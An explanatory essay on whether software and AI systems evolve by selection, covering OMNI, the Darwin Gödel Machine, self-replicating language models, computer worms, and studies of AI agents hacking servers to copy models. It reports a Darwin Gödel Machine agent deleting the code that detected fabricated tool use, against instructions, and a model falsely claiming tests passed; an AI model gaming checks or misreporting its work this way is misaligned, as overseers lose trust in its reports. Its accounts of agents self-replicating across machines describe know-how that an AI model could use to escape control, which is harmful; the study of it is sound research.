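Another way to avoid a fixed target is to select for whatever is interesting. But any simple formula for novelty has boring solutions, such as strings that keep getting longer. OMNI, short for "Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness", asks a language model which tasks would be interesting for an agent to learn next. A later version, OMNI-EPIC, also has models write the code for new tasks and their surroundings.

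ASAL, a system for automating the search for artificial life, applies a similar idea to simulated worlds. It uses a model trained on captioned images to compare pictures of a simulation. The search can then favour simulations that match a written description, or ones that keep producing pictures that are new by the model's measure.

These judges can reward things nobody thought to list. A language model might well have rated Tierra's first parasite as interesting. But the judges' standards come from people. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes OMNI's criterion as "human-aligned interestingness", which seems right. A model trained on human writing has learned what people tend to find new or worthwhile, and researchers choose the model and write its instructions.

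Using a model as a judge stores human selection in the model, even though the model applies no particular person's taste and may reach verdicts that nobody would endorse. A dog breeder's badly trained assistant would also make odd choices, but the dogs would still be selectively bred. To measure how much the stored judgement matters, one could repeat a run with a judge trained on very different material and see whether different things evolve.

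### Three meanings of selection without people

Calling these systems autonomous often conflates three claims: that no person acts in each cycle, that no person set the goal, and that the goal can change.

| System | Does a person act in each cycle? | Who set the goal? | Can the goal change during a run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | No | The user | No, unless the user changes the evaluator |
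| Darwin Gödel Machine | No | The researchers, by choosing a benchmark | No |
| Digital Red Queen | No | The researchers, by writing the scoring rule | The opponents change but the rule does not |
| OMNI | No | The researchers, using a model's picture of human interests | The verdicts can change but the judge does not |
| Tierra | No | Nobody, though Ray set the rules for processor time and death | What succeeds changes as other programs evolve |

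All five systems satisfy the first claim, so meeting it is little evidence that selection is natural. A goal can also change and still depend on people. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led it to valid solutions. Finding the right goal evidently takes longer than writing one down, since Georgiev and colleagues report that setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours.

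### An agent that gamed its test

Automatic selection favors programs that meet the criterion people wrote, even when that differs from what they wanted. Zhang and colleagues found a clear example when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in its language model. When its input was very long, the model sometimes claimed to have used a tool when it hadn't. For example, it might write that it had run tests and that all had passed.

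To detect this, the agent's code added markers to the record whenever the model really used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the checker counted the tool use as made up. One evolved agent, from a lineage that had tried removing made-up tool use from the text, scored 1.67 out of 2 by methods that did reduce the problem. Another got a perfect score after two modifications. It had deleted the code that added the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the checker could no longer detect made-up tool use.

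The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, because agents gamed the test more often when they could see it. Even so, one agent disabled the detector, and the scoring program ranked it above the one that worked on the fault. People still controlled selection in a way they would not have if nobody had set a goal. They had written the scoring rules the program followed, and they could inspect the result and write a better test.

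A program can also fit its test too closely without tampering with it. Using programming contests, Pelleriti and colleagues compared scores on the public tests used during evolution with scores on hidden ones. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30 per cent of their problems. On one problem, a system improved its public score while losing 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests.

### Who does the four jobs

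| Job | AlphaEvolve | Darwin Gödel Machine | Digital Red Queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Code people wrote | Code people wrote, which runs the parent and stores its offspring | Code people wrote |
| Varying | Language models | The parent agent, following another model's suggestion | A language model |
| Selecting | The user's evaluator and a fixed procedure | A benchmark and a fixed parent rule | Battles with earlier warriors, under a fixed scoring rule |
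| Upkeep | People | People | People |

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest to self-replicating code, because an agent that loses the ability to edit code can't have offspring. Only about half of the new agents in the SWE-bench run kept that ability. But an agent can't reproduce until the outside program picks it, and the agent would gain nothing by making extra copies of itself.

AlphaEvolve has started to affect the systems it depends on. It sped up part of the training of Gemini, the family of language models it runs on, and so cut total training time by 1 per cent. It also proposed a circuit that Google built into its AI chips. Engineers still decide whether to use such proposals, and people still build the chips and pay for the electricity.

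## Can a language model reproduce and evolve?

Very small language models can reproduce and evolve by natural selection inside a sandbox, but nobody has shown this for a large one. In AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, language models edited programs but were not copied themselves. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) tried several ways for the model itself to reproduce.

The simplest way for a language model to reproduce is to copy the file that holds its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what it writes. Experiments on real machines have shown that an AI agent with access to a computer can do this with ordinary commands. But the copies are exact, so they have no heritable differences for selection to act on, and the model replicates without evolving.

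An earlier paper, *Neural Network Quine* (2018), describes a network trained to output its own weights (a quine is a program that prints its own code). *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) argues that such a network needs outside machinery to train and copy it, and that it can't evolve on its own because it learns only to reproduce its weights. The programs in the 2021 paper did evolve, and came to train faster. Hintze's main experiments apply a related idea to language models.

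### A text that trains its own offspring

What Hintze's replicator passes on is a text, called the genome. A fixed environment called the box carries each generation through four steps:

1. It gives the model the prompt "Let there be life!", and the model writes out a genome one byte at a time.
2. It runs the genome as a Python program, which writes a second program, the trainer.
3. It runs the trainer, which builds a new model and trains it to write that same genome after that same prompt.
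4. It prompts the new model, and the cycle repeats.

This uses a description twice, as von Neumann's self-reproducing machine does, once as instructions and once as something to copy. The new model doesn't inherit its parent's weights, and the sandbox stops it from reading the parent's file.

The language model gives every possible next byte a probability, and the box picks one at random according to those probabilities, so every byte copied has some chance of mutating. The first genome was 1,791 bytes long, and 43 of its 60 offspring over three generations were exact copies. The copy-fidelity formula used earlier for digital organisms gives an error rate of roughly one byte in 5,400.

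The other 17 offspring were sterile, because nearly any change to Python code breaks it. One mutation made the program save its model as "ox.tering.model" instead of "offspring.model", so the box couldn't find it. To test whether mutations are inherited, Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments to the code, which Python ignores. In one offspring, "ever" became "evs." in a comment. All 20 of its offspring carried the change, and so did all 20 offspring of one of them.

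### A population on a fixed budget

Selection requires mutations that change a replicator without killing it. Hintze therefore used a new ancestor with 48 comment lines called genes. Each gene holds a small piece of arithmetic, and together they determine settings such as the model's size and learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). The trainer skips any line it can't read, so a damaged gene shifts a setting a little and the program still runs. Hintze also gave this ancestor a very low learning rate so that it would copy itself poorly, and only 5.5 per cent of its offspring were exact copies.

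The population had 100 members, and in each generation every member got the same computing budget, B. Training the member used up an amount C, and each offspring cost a fixed amount R from what was left. The number of offspring was

k = ⌊(B − C)/R⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. In trillions of arithmetic operations, B was 40, R was 1 and the ancestor's C was 15.6. The ancestor therefore had (40 − 15.6)/1 = 24.4, or 24 offspring, of which only one or two would be exact copies. The box pooled everyone's offspring and drew 100 at random for the next generation, without scoring them.

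For the first few generations, only about a tenth of the population could reproduce. Then two mutations spread. Each deleted the line break between two genes, merging them into a line the trainer couldn't read, which switched both genes off.

| Genome | What changed | Training cost (C) | Offspring (k) | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
| With the first mutation | Slightly larger model, longer training allowed | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
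| With both mutations | Faster learning, stricter target before training stops | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

The first mutation made training use more resources and left its carrier with three fewer offspring, but six times as many exact copies. By generation 16, copy fidelity had risen to 92 per cent, and all 88 members that could reproduce were descended from the carrier of both mutations. Calculated with the copy-fidelity formula, the error rate had fallen from about one byte in 950 to one in 33,000.

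Here natural selection modestly improved a language model's ability to copy itself. The result comes from one population, whose ancestor Hintze had deliberately handicapped. The 1,791-byte genome made exact copies 72 per cent of the time without any evolution, so the two mutations mostly repaired that handicap.

An earlier population, started from the same ancestor, died out because of its selection rule. Hintze had drawn parents in proportion to 1/C, which rewards only training less. A mutant with ruined genes barely trained, and in generation 17 it filled 99 of the 100 parent slots. None of its offspring could replicate, and the population ended in generation 18. Under the 1/C rule, a model that trains a thousandth as much is a thousand times as likely to be drawn as a parent. Under the fixed budget, even a model that did no training would have only 40 offspring against the ancestor's 24,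 so a sterile mutant can't replace the rest of the population in one generation.

### What selection kept and what drifted

Running populations for hundreds of generations would have taken too many resources, so Hintze also followed three single lineages. Selection in these lineages was artificial, because at each step a program compared several offspring by a fixed rule and replaced the parent with the best usable one, even if it was worse than the parent.

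One lineage carried an abridged short story by Ambrose Bierce in its comments. Its fitness was A²/C, where A is the share of offspring that can reproduce and C is the number of operations needed to make a copy. A is squared because leaving grandchildren takes two successful generations. C fell from 60 trillion to 2.6 billion, a more than 20,000-fold reduction. The model also lost its attention layer, the part that relates each piece of text to what came before. A model that only outputs one text can work by storing which byte belongs in each position, so by then it was barely a language model.

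The rule did not protect the story. Over 300 steps, the story lost its title, "answer" became "answe", and two deletions cut it from 2,141 bytes to 1,282. Every later copy needed fewer resources because of those deletions, so not all of the decay was chance.

Another lineage carried 100 facts written as questions and answers, such as the capital of France. A model trained only on its genome could recite all 100 lines but couldn't answer any of the questions. After Hintze had the trainer teach the answers separately, the ancestor got all 100 right. Knowledge didn't count towards fitness. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines had mutated and the model answered 84 questions correctly. No beneficial mutation of any kind appeared in this lineage.

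The third lineage's genome included 64 letters that control an agent in a simple game, in which it must catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The agent has a blind spot between its sensors and can't tell the two sizes apart from a single sensor reading, so it has to remember earlier readings. The lineage's fitness was the share of 80 trials the agent got right.

A model that has memorised its genome would rarely vary those letters. Hintze therefore gave the trainer a "self-mutator", which trained each model on eight versions of the genome at once. It randomly replaced about one in 16 of the controller's letters in each version and left everything else unchanged. The model learned to predict the unchanged letters with confidence and the controller's letters with less certainty.

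The score started at 0.475 and passed 0.775, the best possible without memory, within eight steps. The controller was perfect at step 107, after an hour and a quarter on one graphics processor. But lineages improved about as fast when an ordinary program mutated the letters, so the language model didn't improve the search. The copying code also decayed, because only the game score counted. A mutation at step 2 doubled the resources needed to make a copy in most of the models tested, and one at step 97 left the self-mutator unable to write three of its 12 letters.

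### When the weights are the genome

Training a new model every generation takes a lot of compute. In another set of experiments, offspring inherited the weights directly. The model still wrote a program, but this program loaded a copy of the model's weights, changed a few at random and saved the result as the child. The program's text also contained a controller for the block game, and models with better controllers had more children.

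Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The ancestor's controller got half the trials right. At the end, the average was 57 to 60 per cent, depending on the mutation rate, and the best population never exceeded 77 per cent.

At the highest rate, each weight had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing. The models had 10,761 weights, so a child differed from its parent in about one weight on average. That was enough to wipe out 75 of the 100 populations. About 70 per cent of the text was copying code, so a mutation that changed the text usually altered something the model needed in order to reproduce. The self-mutator had avoided this problem because it varied only the controller.

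Another 12 populations at that rate stopped changing altogether. In each, the line of code that altered the weights had independently acquired the characters "#0" partway through. Python treats everything after # as a comment, so the program went on copying the weights but no longer mutated them.

### Why exact copying spreads

Suppose a fifth of a mutating model's copies are broken, and beneficial mutations are too rare to matter in the short run. A model that copies itself exactly makes no broken copies, so it leaves 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many working ones. If the population starts with one exact copier for every 99 mutators, the ratio of exact copiers to mutators after 30 generations is 1.25³⁰/99, or about 8 to 1, and exact copiers make up 89 per cent of the population. The mutators can prevail only if one of them gains a large enough beneficial mutation before the exact copiers take over.

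Selection in Avida has also favored short-term success over long-term adaptation. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, found that populations adapted best over about 15,000 generations at a rate of 4.6 mutations per program per generation. When the rate could evolve, it fell far below that, even in populations that started above the best rate and passed through it on the way down. When programs with the best rate competed against otherwise identical programs that never mutated, the non-mutators drove them extinct in all 50 runs, each time in fewer than 40 generations. A low rate also reinforces itself, because improvements become rarer, which gives programs that copy themselves even more exactly longer to take over.

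Living things face the same pressure and still mutate. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* cites Sturtevant's 1937 question of why selection hadn't reduced mutation to zero. One reason is that proofreading and repair take energy and time. Another is the drift barrier, which *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* explains. A gene that adds only a few mutations does so little harm that selection can't reliably remove it from a small population, where chance matters more.

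Neither reason does much to keep software's mutation rate from falling to zero. A computer can copy a file exactly using almost no time or energy, and a change like "#0" takes the mutation rate to zero in one step, without a series of ever smaller gains that could be lost by chance.

Replicators that pass on a text are less exposed, because sampling always leaves some chance of error, but that chance can become tiny. When Hintze asked other AI models to write genomes, two of the seven that worked multiplied the model's scores for each possible byte before the box sampled from them. If the right byte scores 2 points higher than the only alternative, the alternative has a 12 per cent chance of being picked. Multiplying both scores by 16, as one of the genomes did, reduces that chance to about one in 80 trillion.

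### What could keep mutation going

Banning exact copies forces mutation, which doesn't help if most mutations are harmful. Hintze tried such a ban with the inherited weights, giving zero fitness to any child identical to its parent, and all 80 populations died out. Some melted down as before, and in others too few children differed from their parents.

A changing environment can sustain mutation better than a constant one. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) let mutation rates evolve in Avida while switching between two sets of rewarded tasks. When the switch came about every 30 generations, the rate ended about 125 times higher than in a constant environment. When it came every three generations, the rate collapsed, as it did in the constant environment. However, an offspring's rate usually differed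 from its parent's by only about 1 per cent, so no program could stop mutating in a single step. In the example above, exact copiers took over within 30 generations, which is about the time between switches in the first case. If they have displaced every mutator before the switch, none of the remaining programs can adapt.

Keeping several lineages apart avoids that problem. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) required bacteria to switch back and forth, by mutation, between a type that forms mats and one that doesn't. A lineage that failed to produce the required type in time was replaced by a copy of one that had succeeded. In one group of eight lineages, a short stretch of a single gene evolved to mutate about 10,000 times more often than before, while the overall mutation rate stayed the same. Hintze's self-mutator does the same thing, but the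 bacteria evolved the ability. An exact copier would have died out at the next switch without taking the other lineages with it, because they were kept separate.

Engineers who let mutation rates evolve have run into the same trouble, which Kumar, Miikkulainen and Liu (2022) call the vanishing mutation rate problem in *Effective Mutation Rate Adaptation through Group Elite Selection*. They try each rate on a group of candidates and judge it by the best change it produces instead of the average, so a rate that ruins nine candidates but greatly improves the tenth does well. This only works where people already control selection, because an outside program has to do the judging.

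### Teaching a larger model

All these replicators had at most about 1.2 million weights. Hintze also tried Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million weights and is one of the smallest general-purpose language models. Its developers trained it on about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which took roughly 10²³ operations. No genome could contain that much text, so the child has to learn from its parent instead.

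Hintze first trained the model to write a 14,258-byte genome. When run, the genome uses this parent model to generate a large amount of text, then trains a child model from random weights to match the parent's predictions on that text. It also trains the child to write the genome.

The child learned the genome much better than anything else. After about two billion tokens, 13 of 16 genomes it wrote were usable and 11 were exact. But it answered only 28 of 100 factual questions, compared with 79 for its parent, and passed 39 per cent of its attempts at easy programming tasks, compared with 81 per cent for its parent. Across seven standard benchmarks, it beat guessing by about a third as much as its parent did. More training would help, but it's unclear from Hintze's data whether the child would ever catch up.

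The loss resembles genetic drift, the random change that occurs because each generation is a limited sample of the last. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) showed that a simple learner retrained on its parent's output follows the standard model of drift exactly. If a fact appears in one text in a million and the child trains on a million texts, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the fact, so the child can't pass it on. Adding real data works like immigration, and its effect depends on the number of real examples added, not on their share of the total.

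Teaching one child for two billion tokens took three days on a consumer graphics card, or two days on a more powerful rented card for $100 to $200. Teaching a child for ten billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days, and Hintze estimates that a population of 100 would take about four and a half years on the consumer card. Hintze calls this infeasible for now, which is true for a hobbyist. But a company could afford to teach 100 such children at the same rental prices, which would come to roughly $50,000 to $100,000 per generation.

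More importantly, nobody has shown a lasting lineage. Hintze trained one grandchild, using a genome written by a less fully taught child, and the grandchild had no viable offspring. The experiment also had no selection, so it demonstrates a generation or two of imperfect reproduction but not evolution.

It might work better to copy the weights exactly and then train the copy a little further on a body of text that it inherits and changes. The child would keep its parent's knowledge but still differ from it. Hintze suggests this but didn't test it. A model might choose the changes itself, since *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes models deliberately editing their own weights. Models can also have more than one parent. Gilestro found that extra parents didn't help when the child learned from a blend of their outputs, but that merged specialist models could outperform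 every parent when the merge kept each parent's strongest contribution.

Hintze would call copying followed by further training "Lamarckian self-modification" rather than Darwinian evolution, because offspring would inherit what their parents acquired. The process could still meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which don't require mutation to be blind.

### What people and their tools supplied

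| Job | Population on a budget | Block-game lineage | Inherited weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | The model and the trainer, run by the box | The model and the trainer, run by the box | The program the model writes, run by the box |
| Varying | Sampling errors | Sampling errors, steered by the self-mutator | Random changes made by that program |
| Selecting | Cost and accuracy of copying, under Hintze's budget | The game score Hintze chose | The game score Hintze chose |
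| Upkeep | People | People | People |

The population on a budget comes closest to natural selection, because nobody scored its members, but its survival still depended heavily on the budget. If each offspring had used 10 units of the budget instead of 1, the ancestor would have had two offspring instead of 24. Because so few offspring could reproduce, the population would probably have died out before either mutation appeared.

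None of these replicators arose by itself. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote the ancestral genomes and the code for the box, and ran every experiment while Hintze prompted it and checked the results. Given a description of the box, five of nine leading models and two of seven mid-sized open models also wrote a genome whose offspring replicated in turn, but none of the 18 models that Hintze ran locally did. The smallest model that succeeded has 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B, the model Hintze had the resources to teach.

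## Has software that copies itself on real networks evolved?

Software has copied itself across real computers since the 1980s, but it has hardly evolved by itself, because people have supplied nearly all of its useful variation. In tests in 2026, AI agents copied complete language models from machine to machine, and those copies didn't evolve either. But the notes and instructions that travel with a model can change more easily than its weights, and there is some evidence that such changes help later copies.

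### Why viruses and worms have hardly evolved

A computer virus adds its code to other programs or files and runs when they do. A worm is a separate program that spreads over a network. Both copy themselves, and Spafford (1994) asked whether viruses are a form of artificial life.

Computer worms need people less than any digital organism does in one respect, because they don't need anyone's consent to run. A worm copies itself, and nobody has to select which worms spread, because that depends on which computers are vulnerable and which copies security software deletes. The owners of infected machines unintentionally pay for the hardware and electricity. Malware can also infect a very large number of machines. Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of infected devices that someone controls remotely), infected over two million devices, mostly cheap Android TV boxes, according to *Anthropic says small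 AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Viruses and worms don't vary on their own. Ray thought they could replicate but not evolve, and there are good reasons to agree.

First, computers copy files almost perfectly. Suppose that one bit in 10¹⁵ ends up wrong when a worm copies itself (the figure is invented, but real error rates are also tiny). A worm of 100 kilobytes has 800,000 bits, so about one copy in 1.25 billion would contain an error. If the worm copied itself two million times, the chance that any copy contained an error would be about 1 in 600.

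An altered copy of a worm would probably not work, because worms consist of ordinary code, which Ray called brittle. It would take a huge number of copying errors to produce a useful one, and worms make almost none.

Some viruses change with every copy because their programmers gave them a routine that disguises the code. Security software may recognise some disguises and miss others, so the differences affect which copies survive. But a copy that escapes detection usually gives each of its offspring a new disguise, so they are no more likely to escape than those of other copies. The offspring also inherit the routine, but it stays the same from copy to copy.

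Malicious software as a whole still changes quickly, because people write new versions and drop the ones that stop working. One example is Emotet, a long-running piece of malware mentioned in *personality self replicators*, an essay from early 2026. In 2021, law enforcement agencies from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests, but within a year it was spreading again because its operators had rebuilt it, not because it had mutated.

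So people create the variants and the environment does much of the selecting, which is the reverse of dog breeding. An AI agent could in principle create the variants instead, since language models can often edit ordinary code without breaking it. The agent would first have to be able to copy itself.

### The parts an AI agent has to copy

When an AI agent copies itself to a new machine, that machine needs the model's weights, software to run the model, a harness (the code that lets the model use tools and keeps it working on a task) and a prompt that tells the agent what to do.

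In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a set of tests that splits self-replication into component skills, such as obtaining computing power and setting up a copy. None of the seven leading models tested could do every component. They did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to install themselves on it and to keep their access. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. AISI warned that a model that passed every component might still fail to complete the whole process.

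That warning was useful because errors compound over successive steps. A model that gets each of eight steps right 80 per cent of the time completes all eight only 17 per cent of the time.

### Copying from one server to the next

A year later, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, a group that studies the risks of AI, tested the whole process in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They prompted each agent to break into a server they had built with a known weakness and install a working copy of a model there. A run succeeded if the copied model answered requests.

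| Agent | Model it copied | Successful runs, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The highest score in the table is not a case of self-replication, because the Claude and GPT agents installed a different company's model. Claude and GPT run on their developers' computers, and the agents had no access to their own weights. The Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, did copy themselves.

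The rates also leave out refusals, which makes them higher. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, and it copied itself in 7 per cent of all runs. But the rates were rising fast. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, scored 6 per cent on the same test, and Opus 4.6 came out only nine months later.

Air and colleagues tested whether the copies could make more copies. They set up four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first. It copied itself to the second machine, and each new copy then copied itself to the next machine until one reached the fourth. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without anyone intervening. The researchers then stopped the process, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

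This is a real chain of self-replication, but it doesn't show that a population could grow. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts, its numbers grow only if each copy makes more than 1/p attempts before somebody removes it. At 33 per cent, that means more than three attempts. In separate tests of later links in a chain, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 9 per cent of the time at the second link and 6 per cent at the third, which would require more than 11 and more than 15 attempts. (The servers had different weaknesses, so the lower rates don't necessarily mean that copies were worse than the original.)

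Each attempt would also be harder outside the laboratory. The test servers had one easily exploited weakness and no other defences, and the prompt named the target. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* included a similar objection, that the test environments were easy to attack. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck would be finding vulnerable servers with graphics processors powerful enough to run the model, which are still a small share of the machines on the internet. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* included the objection that copying a full model is very different from copying a small worm. The files for Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, over a million times as much as the 100-kilobyte worm in the example above. The copying worked in the tests, but these objections are good reasons to doubt that such an agent would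 spread widely now.

### Small models on cheap devices

The files can be much smaller. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work at Anthropic, tested whether models could spread across household devices instead of expensive servers. They concluded that small models "may be months away" from being able to do so.

Some of their evidence is about getting a model to run. A model with 9 billion weights set up a working model on eight of nine types of hardware. The researchers also split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 Android TV boxes, none of which could hold it alone. The model produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a reply of 300 tokens would take nearly 13 minutes.

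For the main test of copying, the researchers used eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), GLM-5.2 was the only model with downloadable weights that completed the whole cycle, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. GLM-5.2 is larger than the models Anthropic's warning is about. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. The researchers roughly estimate that small models will catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

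The imitation devices didn't require a login, and Zhou and Freeman describe the result as an upper bound on what would happen with real ones. The model that directed the copying ran on a separate server because the devices were too small to run it.

The second limitation matters most here. If the model that does the copying stays on its server and puts different, smaller models on the devices, those models can't multiply without the server, and shutting it down would end the process. The test therefore shows that GLM-5.2 could carry out the steps, but not that a self-sufficient replicator spread.

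Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reported a broader criticism from Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system. Kurtzer wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed", pointing out that the researchers' software launched the programs, that the prompts included instructions to spread, and that access to the machines was left open.

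Kurtzer is right that the experiment shows less than its headline suggests. But the complaint that researchers told the agents to spread matters mainly for whether AI would choose to copy itself, and much less for whether the copies could evolve. Ray's ancestor copied itself only because Ray had written it to. Once copies exist, natural selection acts on how many further copies they leave, whatever the reason for the first one. There is little sign so far that models copy themselves unprompted. Air and colleagues note that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests, though the success rate it measured rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025.

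### What differed between the copies

The parts of an AI agent differ in how far they meet the conditions for evolution:

| Part | Did it differ between copies? | Could further copies inherit the difference? | Evidence of an effect on copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | Yes, if copied from the parent | None |
| Setup on each machine | Yes | Unclear | Not tested |
| Prompt | Not along the chain | Yes | Wording affected refusals |
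| Notes | Yes | Yes, if passed on | Setup succeeded more often |
| Add-on modules | Not tested | Yes, if copied with the model | None |

The weights in Palisade's tests were exact copies. Some agents downloaded the public version from the internet rather than copying their parent's weights. That would seriously hinder evolution, because if an agent acquired better weights and its offspring downloaded the originals, the offspring wouldn't inherit the improvement.

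The copies did differ in the file locations, startup scripts and settings their parents had given them. But each agent worked out for itself how to set up the next machine, so an unusual setup may not have influenced the one after it. To find out, researchers would have to check over several generations whether copies resembled their parents more than unrelated copies resembled each other.

The design of the chain ruled out selection in any case. Each copy had only one machine it could spread to, so a better replicator couldn't leave more offspring than a worse one. The researchers had also arranged for the same prompt to work at every step, and each copy passed that prompt on unchanged.

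A change in that prompt could have mattered a lot. Air and colleagues tried 22 versions across their experiments and found that the wording partly determined how often the Qwen models refused. If copies carried different wordings and passed them on, the versions that met fewer refusals would spread. In these experiments, though, people wrote all the versions and chose which to use.

### Notes for the next copy

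The best evidence for useful change outside the weights comes from Anthropic's experiments. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies of themselves, their success rate at the setup task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as high as 84 per cent in later ones.

The notes changed, later copies received them, and the copies got better at something they need to do to reproduce. This comes closer to the conditions for evolution than anything in Palisade's chain. The notes also avoid both problems that stop worms from evolving. Changes don't depend on copying errors, because the model writes the notes, and a mistaken sentence is less likely to stop a copy from working than a damaged instruction in machine code.

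The advantage could be large. All else equal, a lineage that succeeded at setup 84 per cent of the time would leave about 1.9 times as many working copies per attempt (84/45) as one that succeeded 45 per cent of the time. After five generations, the ratio of its population to the other's would have grown about 23-fold.

But the rise in the average success rate could have come from learning without any selection. If every copy can read the same notes, they all improve together and no lineage gains on another. Natural selection would require separate lineages with different notes, and some lineages would have to displace others.

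Once setup works 84 per cent of the time, even perfect notes could raise the number of copies by only another 19 per cent. To increase it further, notes would have to help with something else, such as coping with a new kind of device.

Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* reported on another experimental worm, built with openly available AI models, which its headline said "learns as it spreads". What a worm learns can contribute to evolution only if its copies inherit the learned information, and if differences in that information affect how well they spread.

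### Agents made mostly of text

Some agents are little more than text. In OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework, an agent's individual character comes from a few files totaling about 50 kilobytes. The framework is free to download and the language model runs on another machine, so an agent can reproduce by copying its files to a rented server and starting a new instance there. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B are more than two million times larger than these files.

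*personality self replicators* argues that these agents could soon begin to evolve. An agent's files can change a lot without breaking it, and parts of them can be combined with another agent's. The versions that spread best would become more common. The essay compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses and considers it less serious than the harm from models escaping with their own weights.

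The argument is plausible, but it describes a possibility, not an observed case. Files of text also copy exactly, so the agents would still need a source of variation. They could edit their own files, or reword their instructions when passing them on. Rewording may not help, though, because a self-spreading message tends to lose its meaning after AI agents have reworded it a few times, much as Tierra's programs broke down when they made too many copying errors.

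Exact copiers might have less of an advantage here than they did among Hintze's models, where mutations were random and mostly harmful. An agent that edits its files deliberately and tests the result before copying itself could avoid many harmful changes. Nobody has measured whether self-edited agents leave more copies than unedited ones.

Each of these agents also needs a server, access to a language model and probably some way to pay for both, and the companies that provide these services can cut it off. An agent might switch to a model it can run itself, but it would then need much better hardware and lose much of the advantage of being small.

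The language model also limits what the text can evolve to do. Selection could favour better instructions, but an instruction has an effect only if the model can follow it. Tierra's simulator limited its programs in a similar way, but when a company releases a better language model, every agent that switches to it gains new abilities at once, although nothing in its own files has evolved.

### Add-ons that leave the model intact

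A replicator could get around this limit by inheriting changes to the model itself, in a form small enough to copy and alter easily. Engineers already customise models with add-ons, small sets of extra weights that they train without changing the original ones. An agent could pass on only its add-on. Its offspring could then download the public model, apply the add-on, and keep what the lineage had gained.

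AI agents can also write such additions directly. *Weight-Space Micromachines* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) describes modules, including a calculator and a mistake detector, that agents attach to a model whose own weights stay frozen. With these modules, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million weights, improved from 41 to 55 per cent on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Each module stays off until needed, and until then the model behaves exactly as it did before.

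In Hintze's experiments with inherited weights, changes often damaged the ability to reproduce. A module that stays off during copying couldn't cause that damage, so a lineage could try new abilities at less risk. But Papailiopoulos measured performance on tests, not reproduction. Testing this would still require an experiment that gives separate lineages different modules or notes, lets each copy pass on its own, and counts each lineage's working descendants.

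## Can the physical world do the selecting?

The physical world has selected among control programs in a few experiments with up to 20 robots, but people built those robots. Nobody has made machines that build varied offspring, with the number of offspring depending on how well each machine copes with its surroundings.

A robot's body matters because friction, heat, a draining battery and slightly crooked wheels can all affect how many copies its program leaves, whether or not a programmer anticipated them.

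### Circuits that used more than their wiring

The clearest evidence that physics adds something comes from electronics. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), Thompson evolved a circuit on a real chip instead of a simulated one. The chip was a grid of small logic units, called cells, and software could set what each cell did and which neighbours it took input from. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid, which took 1,800 bits to configure.

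The task was to distinguish two tones, of 1,000 and 10,000 cycles per second, by giving a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. This was difficult because the circuit had no clock to time the tones with, and its cells respond within a few nanoseconds, while the tones' cycles last roughly 100,000 times longer.

Thompson started with 50 random configurations. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored it by how much its average output differed between the two tones. Higher-scoring configurations had more offspring. Each test took five seconds, so 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. The best circuit looked perfect by generation 3,500, and the last rare errors had disappeared by about generation 4,100.

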